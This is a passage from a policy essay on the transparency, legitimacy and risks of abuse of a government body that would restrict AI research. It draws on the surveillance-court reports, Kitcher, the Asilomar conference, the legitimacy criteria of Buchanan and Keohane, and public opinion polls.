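The surveillance court's annual report must by law include the numbers of applications and refusals and the names of the court's outside advisers, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. Officials still blacked out the numbers of Section 702 certifications submitted and pending in the original report for 2024. The Administrative Office restored both numbers in a corrected version in June 2025, after the executive branch stopped treating them as secret. An AI statute should list the required figures and give the body no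 power to withhold them. It can allow ranges for very small numbers. The U.S. Department of Justice, for example, reports only that surveillance orders targeted between 500 and 999 people in 2025.

The report below uses invented results for a year with 20,000 submissions, of which the classifier flags 1,090, as in the earlier screening example.

| Published figure | Example | What outsiders can check |
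|---|---|---|
| Cases received; sent to expert review | 20,000; 1,090 | Workload and screening |
| Approved; approved with conditions; refused; withdrawn | 760; 210; 80; 40 | Drift toward refusal |
| Approval rate for the five largest companies; for everyone else | 91%; 88% | Favoritism |
| Median days to a decision; share over 90 days | 58; 4% | Delay |
| Refusals appealed; reversed | 36; 9 | Wrongful refusals |
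| Approvals sent to the appeals panel; reversed | 10; 2 | Wrongful approvals |
| Decisions in the blind sample; disagreements | 100; 12 | The body's error rate |
| Cases with secret evidence; with a cleared advocate | 22; 22 | Fairness of closed hearings |
| Categories added; removed | 2; 1 | Growth of the restrictions |
| Compensation paid | $1.4 million | Cost to researchers |

These totals don't describe any method, but a breakdown of refusals by topic could help rivals find one, because a single refusal under "optimizers" would show them where to look. Monthly figures carry a similar risk if a new category appears just after a well-known laboratory submits a project. The body should send its full decisions immediately to the inspector general and the legislative committee, and publish them after five years unless the appeals panel agrees to a delay. If methods become three times as efficient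 each year, they will be 243 times as efficient by then, so few of the old secrets will still be worth keeping.

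## Judging whether the restrictions are legitimate

A body that publishes all these figures may still have no right to restrict anyone's research. A university team that has lost its case and its appeal might argue that no government should forbid an experiment that hurts nobody in the laboratory. It might accept that governments can forbid such experiments, but deny that this body should decide. Or it might accept the body's authority and still ask why it should obey a decision it thinks is wrong.

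The last two complaints concern legitimacy, which *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines as the right to rule. An institution has this right if its officials are morally justified in making and enforcing rules, and if people have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on agreeing with each rule. A club member who has promised to follow the club's rules has such a reason, even for a rule they find silly. A legitimate body can still make bad decisions, and its critics should then try to reform it before they consider defying it. Opinion polls can measure whether people *believe* a body has the right to rule, but not whether it does.

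### The case for free inquiry

Constitutions protect research to different degrees, but the moral argument for free inquiry doesn't depend on them. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defense of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an accepted opinion may be wrong, that a mistaken opinion may contain some truth, and that people who never hear their beliefs challenged come to hold them as prejudices and eventually forget their meaning.

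The belief that some AI research is dangerous may be wrong. A body that stops work on more capable systems also stops some of the studies that could show whether officials have overestimated the danger. Voters deciding whether to keep the body would then have to rely largely on its own evidence.

Research also has benefits that nobody foresees. In *Unacceptable Images*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher gives the examples of abstract work on computation, which led to the word processor and the internet, and breeding experiments on fruit flies, which led to medical genetics. He is describing the view of the "scientific faithful", which he doesn't fully share. Unforeseen benefits mean that a body will sometimes forbid valuable work, but reviewers can't foresee all of a method's harms either, so unpredictability alone doesn't show how the losses compare with the harm avoided.

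Governments also have a bad record of deciding which science to allow. In 1948 the Soviet leadership made the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity official and suppressed genetics, which didn't recover until the mid-1960s. Many geneticists lost their jobs. Nikolai Vavilov, the most famous Soviet geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943.

Soviet officials suppressed genetics because they considered it false and politically suspect. An AI body would instead restrict methods because they work, so it would be less likely to impose a false theory on a whole field. But its officials could still misuse their power by blocking research that embarrasses them, such as a test showing that a model the government relies on is unsafe.

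### The case for limits, and Kitcher's argument

Medical researchers need the consent of the people they experiment on, but someone who builds a dangerous AI system puts people at risk who never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are guesses, and any single training method would add only a small part of the risk. But nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, so the usual approach of allowing an activity and making people pay for the damage would not work.

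Kitcher imagines research showing that anyone could cause an explosion far larger than Hiroshima by cooking broccoli, bananas and bluefish together. He thinks even people with strong faith in science might agree that researchers should not pursue such research. AI methods are a harder case because the same optimizer can help train a medical model and a dangerous one.

Kitcher's main argument about limits concerns research into whether people of a certain sex or race are naturally less suited to some social roles. It runs as follows:

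1. If people take the evidence to show that a disadvantaged group is inferior, the group loses respect and public support. If they take it to show equality, the group gains very little.
2. The questions are so difficult that the evidence will probably be inconclusive.
3. Because of existing prejudice, most people will treat inconclusive evidence as near proof of inferiority.
4. The research will therefore probably harm people who are already worse off and has no real chance of helping them, so scientists ought not to do it.

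Kitcher nevertheless opposes a legal ban, which he calls a "further, illegitimate, step". He thinks people would suspect officials of hiding an unpleasant truth, and that the ban would strengthen the prejudice. He also thinks free inquiry should get the benefit of any doubt.

His critics think he concedes too much, even though he does not propose a ban. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) argues that some of his key premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a research community can overcome bias through open criticism. On this view, scientists can reject the claims of a biased research program without limiting anyone's freedom of speech.

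Neither Kitcher's objection to a ban nor the reply based on Longino applies easily to AI, because both concern research that does harm by changing what people believe. A training method can help someone build a dangerous model whatever the public believes about it. Neither banning the method nor criticizing it would change how well it works, though rivals might learn from a ban that it does work.

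Kitcher's rule about doubt is a bigger obstacle for an AI body, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Supporters of restriction can reply that waiting for clear evidence makes sense only when people can correct a mistake. This reply justifies limits on research that could plausibly lead to irreversible harm. It gives much less support to restricting research to protect jobs, for example, since governments can compensate workers or change course later.

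### Self-government by scientists at Asilomar

Even if some limits are justified, scientists might be able to set them without a government body. Biologists tried this with recombinant DNA before NIH wrote its 1976 guidelines. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford called for a pause on some experiments. The following February, scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume them.

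*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press. The organizers limited attendance mainly to people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research and to experts on its hazards. On the last day, participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands.

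They agreed almost unanimously that most of the research could go ahead if each experiment included suitable containment. The containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments, including some that NIH banned the following year.

Many people regard Asilomar as a success, according to *Trust in Science*. Scientists voluntarily stopped potentially valuable work before anyone was hurt, and resumed it under rules that NIH soon attached to its grants. But they also had a motive of their own. Berg later wrote that researchers had feared a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology.

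*CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Asilomar is a poor model for governing new technology. Nobody from the developing world attended, and the participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later became the center of a long international dispute over genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

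The essay also says that the organizers excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda. The claim about ethics is too strong, because Berg and colleagues list "ethical and legal concerns" as one of the program's five subjects. That session dealt largely with the law, and lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. The criticism about biosecurity is better founded. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend. Meselson could have explained how a government might misuse the new techniques.

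The scientists had hoped to avoid a public discussion, but one soon took place. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that between 1975 and 1977 the American debate shifted from the ethics of altering human beings toward regulation, public involvement and the autonomy of science. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that participants at a recent anniversary meeting included people from China, activists from several continents and members of Indigenous groups.

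Self-government would probably work less well in AI than it did in recombinant DNA research. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the new methods had no practical application yet, so few participants had much money at stake. AI researchers often own shares in companies that sell the results of their work. NIH also controlled the biologists' grants, but companies pay for most frontier AI research.

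AI researchers held their own conference at Asilomar in January 2017. Thousands of people later signed its 23 principles, one of which is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles had no enforcement mechanism, and the leading companies have competed hard ever since.

### Tests for a deciding body

Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for many countries without a world electorate to control them. Keohane later adapted the standard to places with weak governments, and it can also be adapted to a body that restricts AI research. A national body has an advantage because an elected legislature creates it. But voters have little influence over how officials use broad powers, and an AI body's powers would be unusually broad if it could decide what its own categories mean.

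| Criterion | What Buchanan and Keohane require | Test for a deciding body |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democracies that respect rights continue to consent | An elected legislature created the body and has to vote again to keep it |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution doesn't persistently violate basic human rights | It allows no detention without trial and no enforcement that kills bystanders |
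| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do significantly better | Its restrictions delay dangerous capabilities for longer than chip limits alone would |
| Integrity | The institution's conduct matches its stated rules and goals | It treats the government's friends and critics alike |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get information and dispute the institution's goals | Independent researchers can check its claims and argue for its abolition |

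Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to rule is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. They don't treat the criteria as strictly necessary, and would accept an institution that fails one or two of the middle three if there is no workable alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it is able and willing to improve.

An AI body would have most trouble with openness. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, which entitles the buyer to assume the worst. An AI body has to keep some methods secret, so it needs inspectors with security clearances who can examine what it withholds from the public. This helps only if the inspectors answer to somebody other than the officials they inspect. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable for much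 of its history, but mainly to its largest donors, and people affected by its projects had little say.

The body can be more open about its general policy than about individual cases. It could publish its estimates of how fast training is getting cheaper and its evidence for restricting each category of research, and let outside economists and computer scientists try to refute them. Few of these figures would help anyone reproduce a method.

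### Surveillance and state power

Monitoring research means monitoring people, for example through the interviews and resident auditors that Scher proposes. A government could use the same access to find out what its critics are working on.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this objection in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that governments already regulate so many things that one more ban would hardly change their power, and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. They add that the ban would also apply to governments themselves, and that it need not be very invasive because advanced AI currently takes huge numbers of specialized chips.

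The point about chips is weaker than it seems because, according to the same page, people might do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if research into algorithms and chips continues. Governments can therefore leave ordinary computers alone only if they control that research, which is the more invasive task. The promise that governments would be bound too is least reliable for the United States and China, because they can veto inspections.

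Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they expect the risk to be greater on the current path, where AI could help rulers with mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. Their view is plausible for superintelligence, because a government or company that controlled such a system might face no effective opposition.

But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Existing models can transcribe calls and sort messages, and the draft would leave them in use while giving governments new reasons to watch people. Scher and colleagues also give no estimate of either risk. Most importantly, they compare their agreement with unrestricted development, whereas a critic might prefer chip limits and release rules without control of research. The test of comparative benefit must include that option too. MIRI would answer that chip limits fail within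 a few years, but that claim depends on the disputed estimates of algorithmic progress.

Legislators can reduce the danger by forbidding the body from sharing what it learns with the police, tax or immigration authorities, except as evidence of a breach of the research rules. They should also require it to delete interview records after a fixed period.

### Abuse by whoever holds office

A president who can fire the body's members could use it to reward allies and punish opponents. Governments have used research funding this way. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands about its hiring, admissions and governance. The administration said it was acting against antisemitism on campus. In September a federal judge ruled that the cuts were unlawful retaliation.

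A new body that could prohibit research would add more than a little to the powers presidents already have. Harvard could keep its laboratories open with other money while it went to court, but a team under a research prohibition would have to stop work no matter who was willing to fund it.

Favoritism is also harder to detect than an open attack. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its loan conditions more leniently on countries with powerful patrons. He could show this only by comparing many cases. Outsiders could compare an AI body's cases in the same way if it had to record every contact between politicians and its staff about a pending case and publish the list once the case was over.

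### Protection for the largest companies

Restrictions can protect companies that are already ahead. If applying for approvals and keeping records cost every laboratory $400,000 a year, that would be a fifth of the budget of a laboratory that spends $2 million, but only 0.04 percent for a company that spends $1 billion. The body could reduce this burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue and preparing security plans for small teams.

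A more serious problem is that a ban on better methods would keep the companies that were already ahead in the lead for as long as it lasted. The MIRI draft would let companies keep using existing models, the largest of which took more than a hundred times the computation the draft would allow for a new one. A newcomer could not train a model to rival them, and could not legally look for a much more efficient method either.

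Supporters can reply that the leading companies would also lose the most from a halt, because investors value them for models they haven't built yet. That does give a company that expects to stay ahead good reason to oppose a halt, but customers would still have only a few suppliers. A government could require the owners of the largest models to sell access to everyone on equal terms, as many governments do with the owners of telephone networks.

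### Countries without a seat

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would make the final decisions for everyone. Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions for global democracy don't exist, so they would not reject this arrangement merely because the world's people have no equal vote. But they presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies continue to consent to it, and they argue that a government which systematically violates its citizens' rights cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it. They reject a rule that every state must consent, partly because it would let tyrannies veto an institution's legitimacy, whereas the draft gives China a veto over the institution's decisions.

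Smaller democracies could still join, but their consent might not be very free. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak states join the WTO voluntarily, because staying out hurts them so much. Staying out of the AI agreement could hurt a country even more, given the penalties in the draft.

The two strongest countries would also decide which dangers count. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) raises a similar objection to letting a single international commission set the agenda for editing human embryos. Regulatory cultures differ, so the commission's choice of questions would already favor some countries' concerns. In AI, a country with little computing power might worry more about foreign surveillance than about superintelligence, and the draft's research categories don't cover surveillance.

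Scher and colleagues could appeal to the exception for institutions without a workable alternative. They think an agreement needs both Washington and Beijing, and that having no agreement risks extinction. The exception strictly covers only the three substantive criteria, but the same reasoning could extend to democratic consent. It may then justify accepting an undemocratic council for a time, but only to people who think extinction is a serious possibility. People who agree completely about political philosophy could still disagree about whether the council is legitimate, because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

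### What the public says it wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't say what share of the public would be enough, in which countries, or who would measure it. It also requires public support to lift the ban but not to impose it.

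The institute had just polled 2,000 American adults, between 29 September and 5 October. It found that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent wanted development to go ahead as fast as possible with little regulation. The sampling error on the 64 percent is about

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 2,000) ≈ 0.021,

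or 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the majority. The wording might explain part of it. The 64 percent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, and few people would say they wanted it before then.

Gallup asked a different question in April and May 2025, in a survey of about 3,100 American adults. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. This question mentions a downside of rules, but "rules for data security" could mean something as mild as a privacy law.

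People who want rules don't necessarily trust the government that would write them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 44 percent of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Across all the countries, the median share who trusted the European Union to do so was 53 percent, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. A council of the United States and China would therefore consist of the two least trusted of the three.

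These polls are good evidence against the claim that Americans want AI development whatever the consequences, but they don't show that anyone has consented to a body that restricts research. The questions didn't mention prison terms, interviews with scientists or a ban on publishing a paper. A majority also can't consent on behalf of the researchers who would lose their work, and only about one in twenty of the world's adults is American. All three polls predate the order against Fable 5 and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, so opinion may have changed.

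A better poll would describe the body and its drawbacks to half the sample and only its purpose to the other half. If support were much lower in the first group, legislators would know that public support was shallow. But people answering a poll still don't have to study the subject or live with the result. Ireland dealt with this problem when it reconsidered its constitutional ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge heard experts and advocates over five weekends and recommended a change, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters approved repeal in a referendum. A legislature could convene a similar assembly on AI research before its first vote on renewing the body's powers.
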